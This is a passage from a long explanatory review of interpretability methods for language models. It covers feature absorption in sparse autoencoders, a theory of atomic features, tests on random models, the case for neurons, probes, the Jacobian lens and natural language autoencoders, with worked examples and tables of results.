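A list of features for the City of Light could therefore include "Paris" and omit "France" even though the activation contains France at full strength. Someone using the France feature to find texts about France would miss every text about Paris, and the reconstruction error would not show the omission.

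There is also a Paris in Texas, so Paris can appear without France. Chanin and colleagues simulated this by letting the specific concept appear without the general one 5 per cent of the time. Absorption became partial, with the general feature firing at 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present.

### Words that begin with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter, after a few worked examples. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the activation at the word. The probe showed whether the activation contained the letter, and they could compare this result with the features that fired.

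In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a feature for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on, is 0.81 out of 1. But the feature doesn't fire on "short", even though a probe detects the S and the model can spell the word.

Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the probe's S direction as feature 6510's does. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 would be expected to, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

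Chanin and colleagues then tested which features the model's answer depended on. For "short", removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. After they took the S component out of that feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into a feature that anyone would label "short".

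"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. The paper's count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one specific feature clearly takes its place.

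Absorption is worse than ordinary splitting because the exceptions look arbitrary, and finding them means checking individual words. In one dictionary, by contrast, the feature for L had split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, and both were easy to find.

### Reducing absorption

Matryoshka training has the largest measured effect. Bussmann and colleagues found that it reduced absorption roughly tenfold in tests with first letters. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka autoencoders did best on a broader measure, which includes partial absorption and cases where several features share the missing information.

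In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) changed the training text, replacing 30 per cent of the tokens with "..." before running the language model. They hoped to break up the patterns of words that occur together, which encourage absorption. They tested masking on Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 features, so the table shows what it adds to the nested design. Higher scores mean less absorption.

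| Model and training | 20 active features | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary text | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, masked text | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Pythia 160M, ordinary text | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia 160M, masked text | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

Masking helped most when few features were active, and on Gemma it made absorption slightly worse at 80 and 160 active features. In both models, allowing 40 active features instead of 20 helped more than masking did. It isn't obvious why masking should help with first letters, since "short" begins with S whatever words surround it, just as Paris is in France whatever the context. The method may therefore work for some reason other than the one Narayanaswamy and colleagues give.

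A third group of designs builds general and specific features into the dictionary's structure. One of these, *Tree SAE* (2026), also uses the first-letter tests, and it checks for combined features by measuring how much each feature's direction overlaps with its nearest neighbour's.

### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued that all this variation is compatible with a single true list of units. In their account, dictionaries disagree because they are too small or allow too few active features.

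They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this assumption, the model has a very large number, M, of atomic features, each with its own direction, and every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of these directions, each multiplied by a strength that is never negative. The directions are also assumed to be spread out enough that the strengths can be recovered from the sum.

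Their first theorem assumes that the model's inputs include every combination of K atoms at widely varying strengths. Under that assumption, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with even one feature fewer than M would need at least 2K active features for some activations, or at least 100 if K were 50. Any dictionary that matches the atomic one in both size and number of active features has the same features.

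Real autoencoders have far fewer than M features and reconstruct activations only roughly. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. With the right number of active features, a dictionary that is too small still finds the most common atoms in its training data, and a larger one finds more.

They explain why with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word whenever both are present. But the vocabulary would still have two words, and describing a tree on its own would take both: "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the two sometimes appear apart.

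The guarantee is weak because it covers only atoms whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², making the dictionary 100 times as large raises the guaranteed number of recovered atoms only about tenfold. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

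The sidewalk argument doesn't cover Paris and France, because in the simple case Paris never appears without France. A third theorem covers such hierarchies, but it requires the strengths to vary, and in the calculation above both were always 1. If an activation contains France at 1 and Paris at 2, the merged feature alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.5, and removing that error takes a second feature. With a large enough dictionary and enough active features, one feature should then fire whenever France is present and another whenever Paris is. The theorem covers only when the features fire, so the Paris feature's direction may still differ from the true one by some multiple of the France direction.

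The proofs have been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language, so the open question is whether real models satisfy the postulate. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from it:

- Many features in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and the specific ones below them.

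The third prediction implies that a general feature can disappear as a dictionary grows, then return as it grows further. A French version of one of their examples illustrates this. If a dictionary has only one feature for France, Paris and Lyon, that feature will mostly represent France and will fire on all three. With two features, the best split is "France and Paris" and "France and Lyon", so the general France feature disappears. With three, France, Paris and Lyon each get their own feature, so the general one returns.

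### What the tests found

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines can use to find texts with related meanings. The training data contained about 90 million such vectors.

To test the first prediction, they checked which features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger ones, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. The share was 72.6 per cent for the Google model and 69.4 per cent for Nvidia's. For comparison, when the Google dictionary was retrained at the same size from a different random start, 87 per cent of the features had a match.

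At 32,768 features, however, only 54.5 per cent matched after retraining. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries depend more on the random start. In the larger dictionaries, common features were much more likely to reappear than rare ones, as the theory predicts. A feature for France should therefore be more likely to reappear than one for a small French town.

For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, some of which had no datasets in common. Depending on the pair, between 26 and 59 per cent of the features matched. They compared this with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Usually only about 1 per cent of those directions matched, and never more than 15 per cent, so the overlap between autoencoders doesn't come only from similarity between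 the texts.

For the third, they looked for features that identify first letters, places and biological groups. The disappearance and return are clearest for the letters. For each word beginning, the table gives the percentage of such words on which the dictionary's best "starts with a" feature fired.

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
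| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words instead. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active features, as many as the largest ones had. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

The geography test used 69,182 cities and towns, with labels for 87 countries and six continents. For each country or continent, the researchers chose the single feature and threshold that best identified its cities in half of the data, then tested them on the other half. Average F1 scores for both countries and continents were highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. Both general and specific features were therefore easier to find in large dictionaries, but these averages don't show that continent features disappeared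 and came back as the letter features did.

The result is also weaker evidence about Paris than it seems. The inputs were questions, such as "what country is Paris in", and without a question, no dictionary of any size reliably detected the continent. The country and continent tests used different questions, so they don't show that both features fire on the same text, which absorption would prevent. If a France feature fired on every French town except Paris, its F1 score would hardly change.

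In the largest Google dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a general and a more specific feature, including music and jazz, and jazz and John Coltrane. But they selected pairs in which the general feature usually fires on the same text as the specific one, so the count doesn't measure how often a general feature fails to fire when a specific one does.

### From embeddings to a chat model

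These results may not carry over to the middle layers of a chat model, which the City of Light example describes. An embedding summarizes a finished text in a single vector. A chat model has a separate activation for every token, and each activation must also hold information about grammar, position and whatever else later layers need to choose the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next.

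There is reason to expect a less tidy result there. The postulate requires activations to be exact sums of a few directions, but Gao and colleagues' measurements on GPT-4 suggested that some error would remain however large the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues also found more absorption in Gemma Scope's dictionaries of 65,000 features than in those of 16,000. This fits the theory if both sizes fall in the middle range where general features disappear, or if the dictionaries allow too few active features. The theory is harder to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's finding on Pythia that different runs agreed less when more features were allowed to be active.

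In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco whose directions are similar to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. On the atomic theory, these directions overlap because each includes some of a shared San Francisco atom. Peng and colleagues also predict that the directions will separate if the autoencoder allows more active features. Something similar happened in the Google embedding model, where the median similarity between the directions for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072.

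## Do the features belong to the model or to the method?

Even if every dictionary for a model had a France feature, that wouldn't show that the model uses such a unit. People often write about France, and sparse autoencoders favour patterns that recur in a small share of texts. The feature could therefore come from the text and the method, with the model's activations only preserving a pattern already in the text.

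One can take the City of Light picture as making three different claims about France:

- The feature tracks a concept in the text. It fires when the text is about France and is otherwise silent.
- The activation contains the feature's direction. France is one of the directions that add up to the activation.
- The model computes with the direction. Later layers respond to it, and their response helps to produce "Paris".

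Researchers can test whether a feature tracks France by checking which passages make it fire. This doesn't establish what the activation contains, because a feature can fire when its concept is absent, as the Eiffel Tower feature does on omelettes in the invented example, or fail to fire when the concept is present, as in absorption. Researchers need a separate measurement of the activation for that, such as the probe in the first-letter experiments. To show that the model computes with a direction, they have to change the activation along that direction and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in another direction. Steering provides some of this evidence, though it often uses strengths the model never produces by itself.

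### Autoencoders for random models

An autoencoder trained on a model that has learned nothing shouldn't find any learned concepts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether the usual scores reflect this, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions. In this experiment the language model itself was random, whereas Korznikov and colleagues later restricted the autoencoder's directions to random ones.

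| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model |
| Re-randomised, token vectors kept | All weights except the input and output token vectors |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it appears |

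Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of each version. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features from each autoencoder, and a scorer then checked the labels with the fuzzing test on marked tokens.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions also had broadly similar reconstruction quality. Training some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

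The noise control suggests why random models score so well. In an ordinary model, even a random one, the token "Paris" starts with the same vector every time, and the same weights then act on it. The autoencoder can learn a feature for the resulting activation, and "the word Paris" will be an accurate label for that feature. In the noise control, "Paris" has no consistent vector, so such a feature would have nothing to detect.

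More complicated patterns can also survive random weights. In the earlier example, the City of Light activation is 5 × Eiffel Tower + 5 × France + 3 × French language. Multiplying it by any grid of weights W gives:

5 × W(Eiffel Tower) + 5 × W(France) + 3 × W(French language)

Only the directions have changed, not their strengths, so the result is still a sum of three directions. The nonlinear steps in a real model make this less exact, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps roughly preserved this kind of structure. The networks may also create some of it, because their outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were noise. The simulations don't show whether preserving or creating structure matters more in a random language model.

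### Telling trained models from random ones

Scores sometimes do distinguish trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models, and the random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored lower. Earlier work on chess-playing models also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is unlike language, because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

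Another proposed measure is the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires. If a feature fires only on "Paris", its entropy is 0. If its strength is spread equally over "Paris", "Seine", "Louvre" and "Eiffel", its entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

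A feature that fires on many different tokens is better evidence that the model has learned something if it also has an accurate label. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, because the noise control's features also had high entropy, and they fired on many tokens for no reason that a label could describe.

A random model can therefore satisfy the two weaker claims for the word "Paris". A feature can track the word, and the activation can contain the feature's direction, even though the model can't do anything useful with that direction. But a random model shouldn't connect "City of Light" with Paris, because a model has to learn that fact. A Paris feature that fires at the end of "The City of Light is" would therefore be much better evidence of learning than one that fires on the word "Paris".

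Searching a dictionary of tens of thousands of features may also turn up one that fits the chosen prompt by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper notes that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks, so experiments that change features also need comparison cases.

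### What the weights show about a feature

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the model's weights instead of example texts to work out what a feature does. They compare the feature's encoder row with the model's input token vectors to see which tokens would switch the feature on. They also compare the feature's direction with the output token vectors, which is how Neuronpedia produces its lists of promoted tokens.

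The paper calls a feature semantic if it passes three tests. Its top ten tokens must have similar spellings, they must have similar vectors, and the feature's effect must be concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over the layers, 24 per cent of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in the 9B model passed all three tests for promoted tokens.

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test automatically. If the tests were independent, one feature in eight would pass all three, and if the same features passed every test, half would. The result therefore doesn't mean that only a quarter of features are meaningful.

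The tests also favour features that promote similarly spelled tokens. One feature that passes promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share letters but not a meaning. The Llama feature for landmarks in Paris, which promotes "Place", "Invalid" and "Pig", would probably fail.

The change with depth is more informative and depends little on the cutoffs. In Gemma 2, semantic features are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early-layer features are semantic when judged by the tokens they promote, but over 50 per cent are at the last layer. When features are judged by the tokens that activate them, the early layers have a larger share than the late ones. The models differ because Gemma uses the same token vectors for input and output, while Llama has separate ones. The Llama result matches the shift from recognising words to predicting them in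 its Eiffel Tower features.

Liu and Deng then removed semantic features from the passages where those features fired most strongly. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than removing a non-semantic feature with a direction of the same length. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. This result follows to some extent from the definition of a semantic feature, since a direction close to a token's output vector will affect that token's logit unless later layers offset the effect.

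A feature can also matter without promoting any word. When the model reaches "is" in the City of Light prompt, attention brings in information from the earlier words. It computes a query at "is" and a key at each earlier position, then takes the most information from the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. A feature active at "Light" could change that position's key so that attention takes more information from it.

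Liu and Deng found features specialised for directing or attracting attention at every depth of the three models. Depending on the model and layer, removing a feature that directs attention changed the attention from its position a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did. For features that attract attention, the ratio was 9 to 37. These tests show effects inside the model that a label based on texts would leave out.

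The number of these specialists in Gemma 2 also rises and falls every two layers. This matches the model's design, in which layers alternate between attending to nearby tokens and to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate, and its features show no such pattern. The text alone could not produce this difference. But the calculation uses the model's attention weights, so random directions might produce it too. The result therefore doesn't show that the learned directions are the right units.

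### Features that predict wrong answers

A more demanding test is whether changing a feature alters the model's answers. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (October 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They gave Gemma 3 1B and 4B about 1.5 million prompts based on eight sets of questions, varying the wording and the order of the options, and recorded the Gemma Scope 2 features.

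The features did contain information about errors. A classifier using their strengths at the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.715, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

But a feature can predict errors for trivial reasons. If a model is often wrong when the correct option is D, a feature that responds to the letter D will predict errors. The researchers therefore removed features that depended strongly on the option letter, the prompt's wording, the order of the options or properties of the text such as its topic. Only 2,205 of about 81,000 candidates passed these and other filters. From the 300 best, the researchers chose 55 whose directions seemed likely to favour either the right answer or the strongest wrong one.

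They then changed one feature at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by up to four standard deviations. The table shows the results of changing features across the words of the question or the options.

| | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Changes tested | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 35 | 8 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 36 | 13 |
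| Average shift between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, in logits | 0.187 | 0.146 |

The selected features had more influence than random ones, but they almost never changed the answer. When they did, the answer went from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. At the last token of the prompt, they shifted the logits less than random features did. The direction of their effects was also unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

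Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an earlier method for finding features linked to hallucinations. The features it selected shifted the logits at the last token much more, by 1.76 on average, but did not clearly correct more errors. Of the 711 features it used, 679 failed the test for trivial explanations in every setting where the method had selected them.

These results weaken any inference that a feature causes the answer because it predicts the answer. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models compute with features. Errors may not have a single cause that one feature could represent, and several features may carry the same information, so changing one would have little effect. In the Dallas experiment, researchers changed the answer by replacing a whole group of features.

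### The case for neurons

A neuron is part of the model by definition. Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but in late 2026 several researchers challenged that view.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the early examples of superposition in image classifiers. He retrained one of these classifiers with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret before the change, and 99 to 100 per cent were afterwards.

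Cammarata also trained the improved classifier at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. If superposition caused the mixing, smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a separate "pole". For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that extend a concept step by step during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

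Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers traced which earlier neurons made individual neurons fire and which later neurons used their output, then grouped the cases by function. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and these descriptions predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.

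*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, focuses on what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Each neuron always adds the same output vector, multiplied by its activation. A neuron therefore has a direction and a strength, like an autoencoder's feature, but its direction comes from the model's own weights.

They read these output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates a direction in a middle layer into words. Researchers build it by averaging Jacobians over many tokens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A Jacobian is a table of how small changes at one point in a model affect a later point. Unlike Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens, the J-lens therefore accounts for the layers between the middle layer and the output, although only on average.

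Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It adds "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, although the texts have little in common and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

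These studies all find neurons legible, but they mean different things by it.

| Study | What makes a neuron legible | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | One main job for each sign of its output, with small related extensions allowed | About 90 per cent of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Few functions, and a short description that predicts its firing | Most neurons have one dominant function |
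| Shone and Dunlap | It adds one concept at a time | All but about 1 per cent of sampled cases |

None of the results shows that a neuron fires on only one kind of text. Cammarata's estimate depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on text about other sights. Goodfire's 95 per cent comes from easy comparisons with random text. Among passages that don't activate the feature, for example, the invented "Paris" label did much worse on those about nearby subjects than on random ones. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

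### Replies to the case for neurons

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

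The largest model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. A Gemma Scope 2 dictionary describes one layer's activation with far fewer features, 10 to 150, but it also loses more information. If a model's loss were 2.5, a 2.9 per cent rise would be about 0.07, whereas the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders compared earlier raised the loss by 0.25 to 0.58 at a single layer.

Goodfire's figure also leaves out one group of neurons active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share the model had to keep rose from about 8 per cent to 18, or to 12 if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The post doesn't test whether this happens in Goodfire's model, or whether 90 per cent of poles have only one function.

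The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the results hold for nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Older evidence from vision is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components of the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

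The best argument for learned features is that the residual stream has no neurons of its own. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and partly because noise would build up if concepts overlapped everywhere. On this view, even if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers would still need another way to divide up the residual stream.

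The number of neurons supports her view of the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so 36,864 output vectors share a stream of 768 numbers. Many of these vectors must overlap, however clean each neuron is. A large dot product between the stream and one neuron's output vector therefore doesn't show that this neuron caused it.

One could avoid this problem by recording which neurons fired, instead of trying to recover them from the activation. But much of the information in the activation at "is" arrives through attention from earlier positions, so one would also have to trace it back to the neurons at "City", "of" and "Light". The resulting record would explain how the model built the activation, whereas a list of features is meant to describe the activation itself.

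### Paris in neurons and in features

Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of reading on a Paris prompt. The nearest evidence is that researchers have found the step from Dallas to Texas with both transcoder features and ordinary neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

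The two readings may agree on a step like this, but they probably won't match unit by unit. Most features in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had no closely matching neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So for the City of Light, there might be many neurons for France, capitals or French names where a dictionary has a few features with similar labels.

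Neurons can also serve some of the same practical purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, without a dictionary or labelled examples.

Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for a direct comparison, because researchers have already studied both its neurons and its Eiffel Tower features. They could run the City of Light prompt, find the earlier neurons that contribute most to the Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15, including those that contribute through attention, and switch them off. If the feature weakened and "Paris" became less likely, they could restore only the feature's direction and see whether the answer recovered. If it did, the feature would summarise what those neurons compute and later layers use. If the feature weakened but "Paris" stayed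 just as likely, the feature might describe the activation correctly without contributing to this answer.

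## When is a probe or a written description a better reading than a list of features?

Suppose we want to know whether an activation represents Paris. A list of its features might include "the city of Paris". We could also train a probe to detect Paris, use the Jacobian lens to turn the activation into words, or have another language model describe the activation in sentences. The table compares what each tool needs and what it returns.

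| Tool | What it needs beforehand | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Examples labelled as involving Paris or not | One probability |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained dictionary, with labels for its features | Usually dozens of features and their strengths |
| Jacobian lens | A table for each layer, averaged over many prompts | A ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two specially trained copies of the model | A few short paragraphs |

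### Probes

A probe is the simplest choice when we already know which concept we're looking for. A common kind multiplies the activation x by a learned vector w, adds a number b, and converts the result into a probability:

probability of Paris = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

With w = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and b = −2, the invented City of Light activation, (8, 4, 3), scores 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98 per cent. The omelettes activation scores −3.2, which corresponds to 4 per cent.

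A probe for Paris depends heavily on its training examples. If every positive example contains the word "Paris", the probe may learn to detect the word and miss "the City of Light". If none of the negative examples is about Lyon or Rome, it may detect France or capital cities rather than Paris itself.

Researchers can also train a classifier on the strengths of only the few features that differ most between positive and negative examples. This still requires labelled examples, but with so few inputs the classifier might be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

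Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that idea on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Their tests included conditions in which ordinary probes might struggle, such as few examples, incorrect labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. Features sometimes worked better than the ordinary methods on individual datasets. But when the researchers added features to a set of ordinary methods and picked the most promising method for each dataset, the results did not consistently improve.

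Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Its researchers tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A probe on the whole activation did this almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Classifiers using a few features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar kinds, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

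A probe can have an advantage over a list of features because it can use any direction in the activation, so it can pick up information that the dictionary leaves in the reconstruction error. A classifier built on features could also miss some cases because of absorption.

Labelled examples also help explain the difference. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors of harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. So if we have good labelled examples and only need to know whether Paris is present, a probe is probably the best choice. It won't show what else the activation represents, such as whether the question is a trick.

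### Directions defined by their effects

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no labelled examples. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in which changing a middle layer's activation would make the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text.

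Anthropic's researchers averaged Jacobians, the tables of how small changes carry through the model, over 1,000 prompts. Here h is the activation at a middle layer and token position t, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position t′:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), with t′ ≥ t

The Paris direction for that layer is J times the output vector for "Paris", the vector that normally determines the token's logit.

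Suppose activations have two numbers, and J turns a middle-layer activation (a, b) into (2b, a) at the final layer. If the output vector for "Paris" is (1, 0), the Paris score is 2b, so the Paris direction in the middle layer is (0, 2). For the activation (0, 3), the score is 6. The older logit lens gives 0 because it applies the output vector directly to the middle layer, which leaves out how later layers move the information.

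A change might make "Paris" more likely in one prompt for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, so averaging over many texts is necessary to find the effect the change tends to have.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few features and, in the basic designs, without regard to what later layers do. The J-lens instead finds directions only by their effects on the output, so it can leave out a large part of the activation that has little influence on what the model might output. Each J-lens direction also has a name, because it corresponds to a token.

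*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 counting to five after being told to "introspect deeply". The model's answer contained only the count, but the J-lens also found "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" in its activations. When the researchers suppressed the parts of activations that a few J-lens directions can describe, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. So these directions seem to matter to the model's computation, though the test doesn't show that each one represents a separate concept.

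The lens also seems more reproducible than a dictionary. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, compared the directions from two independent calculations for the same model. The two sets scored about 0.997 on a measure of how the directions relate to one another, where 1 means identical geometry. An AI model ran most of the article's experiments and wrote most of its text. The score isn't directly comparable with the share of features that two dictionaries have in common, but the lens should vary less because it is an average and doesn't start from random directions. It does change when the average is taken over different texts.

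In its basic form, the lens is also limited to single-token concepts, so it might have a direction for "Paris" but not for "Eiffel Tower". Its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved it by grouping similar activations, calculating a Jacobian for each group, and mostly discarding groups that gave poor results. Their J++ lens more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning.

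For the City of Light prompt, finding "Paris" at the last token might show only that the model is about to output it. A better test would be the prompt "The country whose capital is the City of Light is", where the answer is France. If the lens showed "Paris" in the middle layers, the model would probably be using it as an intermediate step.

### How a model learns to describe activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of feature strengths with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the language model they were studying. One copy, the verbaliser, describes an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description.

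Each round of training has four steps:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's vector in its prompt, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor reads the description and produces a vector. It doesn't see the original text or activation.
3. The training program measures the squared distance between this vector and the original activation.
4. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small distances.

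The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, which tries out descriptions and rewards the better ones, because the choice between words is discrete and so has no gradient.

Suppose the activation is (8, 4, 3) again. The training program first scales it to length one, giving about (0.85, 0.42, 0.32). If the description mentions the Eiffel Tower and France but not the French language, the reconstructor might produce (0.89, 0.45, 0), with a squared error of about 0.10. If adding "and the French language" reduces the error to 0.01, the verbaliser will learn to include it.

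An ordinary copy of the model would write nonsense as the verbaliser, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model might be thinking at the end of each. They trained both copies on these descriptions before the main training. After this preparation, the copies explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

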